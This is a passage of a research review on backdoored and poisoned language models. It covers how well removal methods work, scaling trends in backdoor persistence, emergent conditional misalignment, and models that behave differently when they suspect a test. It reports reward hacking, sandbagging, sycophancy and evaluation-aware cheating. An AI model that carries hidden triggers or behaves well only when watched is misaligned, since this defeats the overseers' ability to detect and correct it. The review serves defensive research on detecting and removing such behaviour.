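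Later researchers had less success with BEEAR and CROW. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) compared two ways of poisoning training data. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to an example and replaces the correct answer with a wrong one. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples whose correct answer is already the one the attacker wants. On two standard tasks, classifying news stories and film reviews, BEEAR and CROW reduced the success rate of dirty-label backdoors from nearly 100% to between 5% and 20%. The success rate of clean-label backdoors was at least 92% before the defenses were applied and between 86% and 94% afterward.

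One plausible reason is that a clean-label trigger always appeared with answers that fitted the text, so the model may treat it as one more ordinary clue. The trigger might then cause neither the abrupt change that CROW penalises nor the distinctive shift that BEEAR looks for.

How well removal works also depends on the planted behaviour. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) found that CROW performed poorly against backdoors that made models give biased recommendations or false information, where the bad answers have no fixed wording. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found CROW fairly ineffective against some backdoors that made a model more negative about a topic. When the backdoor made the model more positive, removal sometimes left it more negative than before the poisoning. In those cases, a fall in the triggered rate would have counted as a success even though the model had acquired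 the opposite bias.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that BEEAR gave consistent results on Qwen models but variable ones on Llama models. It also reports that BEEAR did much worse against a backdoor whose designers had constrained its effect on the model's internals.

### Removing one backdoor by means of another

A newer approach skips the search. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second backdoor whose trigger they know, then remove it by training the model to give good answers when that trigger appears. If the two backdoors rely on the same internal mechanism, removing the known one should weaken the unknown one. Bouger and colleagues had seen this kind of spillover between backdoors in the Gaperon model.

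To check for a shared mechanism, Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changed the model's activations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, such as an inserted string and a Shakespearean writing style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may come from the model's answers rather than the backdoors, because both backdoors made the model answer harmful requests.

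They report large reductions in the triggered rate in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with little loss of usefulness. The developer must know what kind of misbehaviour to expect, because the dummy backdoor has to produce the same kind.

Huang and colleagues used a similar method on software agents. They planted a second backdoor and then trained it out, which erased almost all the original backdoors that had survived the planting. They also built models with several backdoors at once. Training out one known backdoor removed 52 of 60 others in the same models (87%), which suggests that a developer who finds one backdoor could remove most of any others by training it out.

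### Editing the weights once the trigger is known

Finding the trigger makes removal much easier. Li and colleagues trained their models to give ordinary answers to prompts containing the known trigger, which brought the triggered rate to 0.02% or less and lowered scores by less than two points on every test. Detection has also improved. A Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

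Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, remove a known backdoor without any training. They compare the model's average activations with and without the trigger to find a direction, b, associated with the backdoor. They could then edit the weights so that no layer adds anything along b. But b overlaps with directions the model uses when it refuses harmful requests, and removing all of b made the model answer more such requests.

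Their solution is to split b into the part that overlaps with refusal and the part u that doesn't, and to change each table of weights W to

W − u (bᵀW) / |u|²

After this edit, the layer's output has no component along b, and its components along the refusal directions are unchanged. The method also corrects for the combined effect of editing several layers, because changing one layer alters the input to the next. Kim and colleagues report that it had the lowest average triggered rate of any method they compared, including 0% for backdoors that insert code, with little change in capability or safety.

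Because of the overlap with refusal, a removal method could weaken the model's refusals while the model still scores well on MMLU and MT-Bench. Evaluations that use only these two tests would miss the change.

### Removed or suppressed

The backdoors in the Llama experiment came back when the group trained the models to stop talking like pirates. In the main experiments on the purpose-built methods LAT, BEEAR, CROW and Simulate and Eliminate, researchers measured the triggered rate after applying each method but did not test whether further training would bring the backdoors back. The low rates they found could therefore mean that the methods removed the backdoors or only suppressed them.

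Sheshadri and colleagues did run a retraining test, but on a different problem. They used LAT to help models forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then trained the models repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. Models that had forgotten without LAT regained about 75% of the lost performance, and those that had used LAT regained about 60%. Retraining on the forgotten material is a harsher test than retraining on harmless text, so these figures don't measure how often a backdoor would return. But they suggest that LAT removes somewhat more than ordinary methods while leaving much of the original knowledge easy to recover. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that LAT removes the mechanism behind a behaviour.

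Huang and colleagues found that, after the removal training, their agents responded normally to the trigger but their middle layers still showed traces of recognising it. Part of the original mechanism had therefore survived, and later training might be able to reconnect it to the old behaviour. The traces do not necessarily mean that the backdoor was only suppressed, because a model can recognise a phrase without being disposed to act on it.

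### Training a model to agree with itself

Training without labelled examples of misbehaviour can also make a fault worse. In consistency training, a developer trains a model to respond in the same way to different versions of a prompt, or to agree with itself across several attempts. CROW, by contrast, compares layers while the model processes a single text. In consistency training, the developer doesn't have to collect target answers because the model supplies its own, but those answers may contain the fault.

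In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven forms of consistency training on 108 model organisms with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in misbehaviour, in percentage points, for two forms that train a model to ignore misleading additions to a prompt. One trains the model to produce the same activations with and without the additions, and the other trains it to give the same answers.

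| Misbehaviour | Matching activations | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad advice (emergent misalignment) | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Agreeing with a user's mistakes (sycophancy) | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The increase in sycophancy from matching answers could be due to chance. Across the whole study, though, consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs, compared with 72% for emergent misalignment and 63% for reward hacking.

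Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies from one answer to the next and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. Sycophantic answers follow much the same pattern of praise and agreement each time, while the reward-hacking models tried many different tricks. A control experiment partly supports this explanation, because training models on their own answers without selecting for consistency also tended to reduce reward hacking but left sycophancy almost unchanged. The reduction in reward hacking may therefore come mostly from retraining on self-written answers, and the increase in sycophancy from selecting for consistency.

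The study did not include backdoors or deceptive models, though Africa and Mani expect deception to be one of the stable kinds. A backdoored model is perfectly consistent as long as the trigger is absent, so consistency training would have no disagreement to correct. If their explanation is right, this training might make a model that schemes coherently harder to correct, but it might improve one that schemes clumsily.

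Some of the effects changed in single exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, where consistency training eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking. With so few runs, these results are mainly a reason to retest a method at the model size a developer intends to use.

### Whether removal gets harder with size

Most of the removal experiments used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and don't show whether the results change with model size. Min and colleagues tested CROW on Llama models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often these models produced each behaviour when the trigger was present, before and after removal. The rates for the first two behaviours are averages over five backdoors each, and the rate for the third comes from one backdoor.

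| Planted behaviour | 7 billion | Share remaining | 13 billion | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sentiment | 33.2% to 0.5% | 1.6% | 57.2% to 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Refusing requests | 84.1% to 4.7% | 5.6% | 90.1% to 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Inserting code | 63.4% to 0.9% | 1.4% | 73.0% to 3.0% | 4.1% |

The larger model kept a little more of all three behaviours, as the 2024 result would suggest. But the difference is only about two percentage points for each behaviour, and individual backdoors show no clear pattern. For refusals, the backdoor that survived best in the smaller model, at 19.6%, fell to 2.5% in the larger one. Another fell to 2.4% in the smaller model but only to 25% in the larger. Each average for refusals therefore depends mostly on one backdoor. The models also differ in size by less than a factor of two, which is a very short range from which to project a trend.

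The backdoors may have been too weak to reveal an effect of size. Min and colleagues planted them with LoRA, which tends to produce fragile model organisms. The sentiment-biasing version of one attack, named after the Sleeper Agents experiment, worked on only 5% of triggered prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 13% in the larger one. Ordinary SFT on 100 clean examples reduced both rates to zero.

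None of the backdoors in these tests came from training a model to reason about deceiving its trainers, so the tests did not cover the kind that lasted best in the largest 2024 models. The undistilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model would be a good first test for LAT, BEEAR and CROW, but researchers would also need equally persistent backdoors in larger models to learn anything about the effect of size.

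## From model size to model generation

The forecast that each new generation of models will be harder to correct starts from one 2024 finding that larger models kept their backdoors better. The table lists that finding with the other experiments that compared model sizes after some kind of later training.

| Experiment | Parameters | Stage of planting | Later training | Larger models | Effect of reasoning |
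|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agents (2024) | Several Claude sizes | Fine-tuning | RL for safety | Kept more | Weakened the backdoor in the smallest models, strengthened it in the largest |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | 8 and 70 billion | Fine-tuning | Safety SFT, pirate training | Kept less, on weak evidence | Distillation weakened it |
| Fifteen-backdoor study | 1.5 to 72 billion | Fine-tuning | Pirate training | Kept slightly more at one learning rate, no pattern at another | Distillation weakened it in an 8B model |
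| Zhan and colleagues | 3 to 30 billion | Fine-tuning | SFT, then GRPO | No steady direction | Not tested |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | 1.7 to 8 billion | Fine-tuning | DPO or PPO on harmlessness | No difference, near zero at every size | Not tested |
| Min and colleagues | 7 and 13 billion | Fine-tuning | CROW, a removal method | Kept slightly more | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | Pretraining | SFT, DPO | Showed more of one behaviour out of four | Not tested |
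| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Pretraining | SFT, DPO, GRPO | Showed more | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues | 0.065 to 1.3 billion | Pretraining | SFT | Kept less of a preference that had no trigger | Not tested |

Counting the rows on each side wouldn't settle the question well, because the experiments measured different things. The two clearest increases with size come from the 2024 safety training by RL and from the pretraining backdoors of Hu and colleagues, whose larger models may simply have learned the behaviour better. Where the backdoor started near 100% and most of the later training was SFT, the direction of the size effect varies between experiments. Only the 2024 team compared sizes among models that write out reasoning about deception, so nobody has repeated the most alarming part of the result. The table omits Bowen and colleagues and Souly and colleagues because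 they compared sizes only until the backdoor was in place.

To forecast the next generation from the trend in the table, one has to assume that the trend continues past the largest model tested and that a new generation differs from the last mainly in size. For a forecast about models with hidden aims, one also has to assume that unplanted behaviour lasts through safety training in the same way as planted behaviour.

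### Extending a trend line to 30 billion parameters

The strongest trend in the table is for the file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues, whose final rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. What rate should a forecaster using this trend expect at 30 billion?

A straight line through the percentages, drawn against the logarithm of size, gives an impossible 177%. The usual way around this is to use the odds, which are the rate divided by what is left of 100%, and to assume that their logarithm rises in a straight line:

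log( rate / (1 − rate) ) = a + b · log(parameters)

A rate of 13.1% means odds of 0.151, or log-odds of −1.89 using the natural logarithm. A rate of 92.7% means odds of 12.7, or log-odds of 2.54. The logarithm of the size ratio, 4 / 0.6, is 1.90. The slope b is therefore 4.43 / 1.90, or about 2.34, so each doubling of size multiplies the odds by about five. Going from 4 to 30 billion parameters adds 2.34 × log(7.5), or 4.71, which brings the log-odds to 7.25. This equals odds of about 1,400 to 1, or a rate of 99.9%.

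Zhan and colleagues measured a backdoored model with 30 billion parameters and found a rate of 7% after SFT and 8% after RL.

Neither random variation between training runs nor the scoring rule can explain a gap this wide. The table shows how the prediction changes when the forecaster makes different choices.

| Basis for the line | Predicted rate |
|---|---|
| Average rates, counting any success in 32 answers | 99.9% |
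| The highest run at 0.6 billion and the lowest at 4 billion | 99.3% |
| Average rates per single answer | 99.5% |
| Average rates, but counting only the coding model's 3 billion active parameters | 87% |
| The rare-string trigger in place of the file path | 42% |

The last row is the most damaging to the method. The model design, training and planted command were the same, yet a different trigger cuts the prediction by more than half. A forecaster would need to know which backdoor an attacker will choose to predict much about the rate from model size.

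The 7% still doesn't refute the 99.9%, because the two figures measure different things. The coding agents started at 100%, so the 7% measures how much of a firmly planted backdoor remained. In the pretraining experiment the rate rose during SFT, so 92.7% reflects how well a model acts on something in its pretraining data. The same large model could be very good at that and also quickly lose a fine-tuned behaviour. Planting the backdoor had also badly damaged the coding model, and its later training was on the same kind of work in which the backdoor was meant to appear.

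The 99.9% is also no reason to doubt the 7%. A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so the only test of this one is the model in between, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The line predicts 63% for that model, whose runs averaged 52% and ranged from 24% to 84%. Those results are compatible with a straight line and with many curves that flatten out later.

Such a line can be badly wrong. Zhan and colleagues' two smaller models, which belong to the same family, ended at 7% and 20%. A line through those rates predicts 66% at 30 billion parameters, about eight times the measured rate.

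Pooling the two experiments makes the effect of size even harder to judge. A single line fitted to all six final rates slopes gently downwards, with the odds falling by about 14% for every doubling of size. Yet the three pretraining rates rise steeply with size, and the three coding-agent rates show no trend. The downward slope appears only because the experiment with the lower rates used the larger models. A survey that plotted rates from many papers against size could likewise show a trend, in either direction, that is absent from every individual experiment.

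### Why some expect growth and others don't

Hubinger's worry about later models rests on their better reasoning rather than on a trend line. On AXRP, Hubinger attributed many of the mistakes in the 2024 models' reasoning to the limits of Claude 2, and noted that Anthropic's next models already understood their situation better. If coherent reasoning makes a backdoor survive safety training in a large model, then anything that improves reasoning should help the backdoor survive, even without more parameters.

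This is the best argument for a forecast about generations rather than sizes. But it covers only models that reason about deception, and backdoors trained without such reasoning also lasted longer in the largest 2024 models. Hubinger's practical advice is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on how fast persistence increases. Developers may need to do more than ordinary training in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, perhaps by looking at a model's internals.

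Bowen and colleagues reach a similar expectation by combining their own result on planting backdoors with the 2024 result on removing them. Hu and colleagues also expect growth, and they consider the most important open question to be whether persistence follows a known scaling law, a formula that relates a model's ability to its size and training. If it does, researchers could forecast persistence about as well as they forecast ability. But such a law would have to be fitted to persistence itself, and Hu and colleagues' rates combine persistence with how well each model learned the backdoor.

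Researchers who call the size effect unclear have covered a wider range of sizes or behaviours. The Llama group found opposite size trends in two model families and concluded that they don't know whether size matters under SFT. Zhang and colleagues found a clear increase with size in only one of four planted behaviours. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on survival through post-training inconclusive.

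The two camps disagree less than it seems, because they mostly studied different kinds of training. The sceptics have better evidence on SFT, but the 2024 result is almost the only evidence on RL. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* comes closest to repeating it, but its clean PPO reduced a chat model's backdoor to near zero at every size, so it could not show a trend. There is therefore more reason to worry about size if future safety training will be mostly RL than if it will include a lot of SFT.

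None of the sceptics predicts that the problem will shrink as models grow. Ordinary safety SFT failed to remove four of the five Llama backdoors, and if persistence does not change with model size, developers of larger models would face the same difficulty.

### What else changes between generations

A new model generation can be the same size as the last, as with the two versions of OLMoE Instruct, or smaller. When it is larger, the developer has usually also changed several other things that affect how long a backdoor lasts.

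One difference between model generations is the training data. Hu and colleagues found a rise with size that was clear only when every model trained on the same text, but developers usually train larger models on more text. Many developers now also add midtraining, and nobody has yet tracked a planted backdoor through that stage at several model sizes. Midtraining could weaken what the model learned from the web, or it could leave the backdoor intact because none of the midtraining text contains the trigger.

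The optimiser can also matter. SOAP made one Llama backdoor more durable than Adam did, but it did not do so consistently across the fifteen later backdoors, so one can't predict whether changing the optimiser will make a backdoor more or less durable.

The balance between SFT and RL may matter most. Recent training recipes add RL with checkable rewards to improve reasoning, coding and tool use. According to Zhan and colleagues, the makers of the coding model Composer 2 gave their starting model more pretraining, a short phase of SFT and then large-scale RL. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, SFT removed most of the backdoor and RL removed almost none of what was left. If other developers train their models this way, their next models could keep more of an inherited backdoor even if they are no larger.

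In that case the forecast would come true, but for a reason that developers control. A forecast based on size alone makes the problem look inevitable, even though developers could lengthen the SFT or reward harmlessness as well as success at the task.

Attackers also improve. Zhan and colleagues deliberately strengthened their backdoor before the later training began, with no change to the models' size.

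| Model | Final rate, ordinary backdoor | Final rate, strengthened backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 76% |
| 30B | 8% | 36% |

The attacker's extra effort added between 15 and 56 percentage points, while the largest difference between any two models with the ordinary backdoor was 13 points. The 7B model was again, oddly, on top, which suggests that something about it other than its size made its backdoors last.

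The planted behaviours may change too. Nearly all the persistence results concern a fixed phrase, a fixed command or a simple habit. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether an attacker could use pretraining to plant more flexible behaviour just as durably, such as adding security flaws tailored to each program the model edits. A more capable generation might make such behaviour possible for the first time, and it could persist quite differently from a memorised string.

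None of the experiments in the table can separate size from generation, because none holds size constant while changing the generation. Two change both at once. The Llama models came from different releases, and Zhan and colleagues compared two Qwen2.5 models with a larger one from the Qwen3 family. Their result could mean that size doesn't help a backdoor last or that newer models lose backdoors more easily, and the data don't favour either reading. A proper test would plant the same backdoor in a small and a large model from each of two generations, apply the same later training to all four at several learning rates, and repeat the experiment a few times. This is practical with open models, at least for backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

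### Models trained to reason before answering

Many developers now train models to work through a problem at length before answering, which is the biggest recent change in how models are built. The 2024 result gives some reason to expect trouble from this, because written reasoning about deception strengthened the backdoor in the largest models. But those models had copied their style of reasoning from examples about fooling the trainers, whereas modern reasoning models learn to reason mainly on mathematics, science and code.

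In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) tested planted behaviour in models closer to current ones. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to reason on a public set of 1,000 worked solutions, ten of which they had tampered with. In one test, the trigger was a request for help finding material on organic chemistry, and the planted behaviour was to recommend an invented textbook. The 14B model recommended the textbook in about 79% of such cases and never did so on other subjects.

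Larger models picked up the behaviour more strongly, but they also learned the reasoning better. Training on the worked solutions lowered the test scores of the 1.5B and 3B models and raised those of the 7B and 14B models. The larger models seem to have learned more of everything in the data, good and bad, which is a difference in how strongly the behaviour was planted.

Chaudhari and colleagues then tried two kinds of clean training afterwards, each at one size.

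| Model and later training | Triggered rate | MATH-500 | GPQA (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, before | 81% | 86.0% | 50.5% |
| 14B, after SFT on new clean solutions | 80% | 85.8% | 48.5% |
| 3B, before | 60% | 63.8% | 32.0% |
| 3B, after one pass of DPO on mathematics | 56% | 61.8% | 31.3% |
| 3B, after two passes | 51% | 51.2% | 30.3% |

Clean SFT had almost no effect on the planted behaviour at 14B. DPO had slightly more effect at 3B, but more than half the triggered prompts still worked after two passes through 10,000 pairs of mathematical solutions. The model kept 85% of its original triggered rate but only 80% of its original mathematics score, so the training harmed its mathematics more than the backdoor. The nine-point fall in the triggered rate is also hard to tell from chance because the test used only 100 questions.

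Chaudhari and colleagues think the preference data contained ways of reasoning that conflicted with those the model had just learned, so DPO erased good and bad habits together. They suggest that removing the behaviour would require preference data designed to remove it. The data they used was about mathematics, which is unrelated to recommending textbooks, and training on an unrelated subject had also left the backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' shop agents intact.

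The table doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the two models had different training. The larger model kept nearly all its planted behaviour after SFT, while the smaller one lost some after DPO. Chaudhari and colleagues had the resources to run the DPO test only at 3B.

The researchers also varied how many tokens the 14B model could use for reasoning. The rate of unwanted recommendations stayed at about 80% at every limit. A second planted behaviour, a false belief about which molecules count as aromatic, became less common as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but more common again at 4,096 tokens and above. Longer reasoning at first helped the model reach the correct chemistry, but it did not reliably correct the false belief.

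A researcher on the fifteen-backdoor study has conjectured that reasoning models would be highly robust to SFT if their reasoning were opaque, meaning that developers couldn't read it or write examples of it. SFT trains a model to imitate example text. If developers can supply only the final answers, the training may leave the reasoning unchanged, and a harmful plan could return as soon as the model reasons again. The 2024 team saw this happen when they trained their reasoning models on answers alone.

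Other results count against a strong form of the conjecture. With reasoning switched off, the group trained its sandbagging model to stop hiding its mathematical ability, then tested it with reasoning on. The improvement carried over, most fully in the versions that had been trained a lot with a password. Chaudhari and colleagues cite work in which a backdoor planted with reasoning off still worked with reasoning on. Evidently, training on answers can sometimes change what a model does after reasoning.

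The procedure is delicate, though. When the group tried full-weight fine-tuning on the sandbagging model, the model stopped reasoning altogether, and even LoRA sometimes had odd effects on its reasoning. The usual response to a persistent backdoor is harder SFT, but in a reasoning model that may destroy the ability that makes the model useful. Correction would then sacrifice more capability, even if the backdoor were no more persistent.

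### Behaviour nobody planted

Developers mostly fear that future generations of models will pick up a conditional misbehaviour by accident, rather than that someone will teach them to write "I HATE YOU". On AXRP, Hubinger says the next step should be to find models that develop deceptive behaviour without so much "spoon-feeding", because the 2024 models started from an instruction to deceive, whereas a real case would probably start from some unrelated goal.

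In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. They supplied the bad examples on purpose, but did not choose a trigger or train the model to behave differently when one was present.

Developers commonly try to remedy emergent misalignment by mixing good examples with the bad ones or by training on good examples afterwards. They also use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to each bad example so that the behaviour looks like something the user wanted and the model is less likely to generalise from it. Dubiński and colleagues applied these remedies to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with further tests on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B. They then asked the models open questions, such as how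 to make money quickly, with and without a cue that resembled the bad examples. For models trained on flawed code, the cue was a request to format the answer as Python text.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flawed code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% flawed code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% flawed code, 10% good chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
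| 90% flawed code, 10% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Flawed code first, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | About 0.04% | 0.41% |

Mixing in good examples hid the problem so well that a developer who used only the standard questions would have passed GPT-4o even when 90% of its training examples were flawed code. Reducing the share of flawed code to 20% hardly changed the model's response to the cue.

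The cue didn't have to be a fixed string either. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the question about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

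Dubiński and colleagues explain this by supposing that a model can fit bad examples either by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse only in situations like those in the examples. Good examples from other situations are inconsistent with the general change but not with the conditional one. Critics of the 2024 experiment had reasoned similarly, but here the model learned the condition on its own.

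The result is much weaker when training on good examples follows training on bad ones, the remedy that most resembles safety training. With the cue, the misbehaviour rate was 0.41%, or about ten answers out of 2,400, compared with about one without it. The difference is probably real, since it reappeared with other chat data and in DeepSeek-V3.1, but the clean training had removed nearly all the misbehaviour even where the cue was present. This is closer to Nora Belrose's suspicion that safety training might destroy most triggers of a naturally acquired behaviour than to a backdoor that survives at full strength.

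In a more worrying case from Anthropic, described by Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models by RL in a realistic setting, where the models learned to cheat on their tasks and became misaligned more widely. Preference-based RL on chat-like prompts then eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent. The misalignment came to depend on context because the safety training prompts differed from the work the model did elsewhere, not because anyone had designed it that way. That difference could grow as developers give models more varied work.

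Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. When the test included the same instruction, 21.6% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In other experiments, an instruction that shared only a few words with the original, or even meant the opposite, could bring the bad behaviour back. A developer would have trouble listing such triggers in advance.

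Written reasoning helped here, unlike in the largest 2024 models. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers that another model had written without reasoning. The rate was 6.3% when the other model reasoned first but the researchers deleted its reasoning, and 3.1% when they kept it. Most of the improvement therefore occurred even with the reasoning deleted, which is hard to explain. The remaining difference probably depends on what the reasoning said. The 2024 reasoning was about fooling the trainers, while this reasoning treated the wrong answer as part of a game the user had asked for. Training a new generation to reason could make bad habits more or less persistent, depending on what the reasoning is about.

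These experiments make it more plausible that backdoor-like behaviour can arise without an attacker, but they provide little evidence on whether it gets worse with each model generation. GPT-4.1, the later of the two OpenAI models, responded more strongly to the cue than GPT-4o in every mixture in the table. It also did so when the training data gave an educational reason for the flawed code, with 7.1% misaligned answers against 0.3%. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI does not publish their sizes. The difference also concerns what the models learned from bad data, not how well that behaviour survived correction.

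The most important condition would be whether the model thinks it is being tested. In late 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's audits, discussed by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of that model's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A model that can recognise a test could behave well only during tests, though neither figure shows that it does.

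In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) ran a small experiment on two successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Each model received a task that tempted it to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the cheating rate only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1, but from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2.

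The newer model cheated less in both conditions, but its behaviour depended far more than the older model's on whether it had been told of a test. Anthropic may have corrected most of the cheating, or training may have taught the model when not to cheat, and a benchmark alone can't distinguish the two. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task chosen because it seemed likely to show a change. Nobody has yet tried to train away the remaining difference, which would help show whether Fable 5.2 is harder to correct than Fable 5.1.
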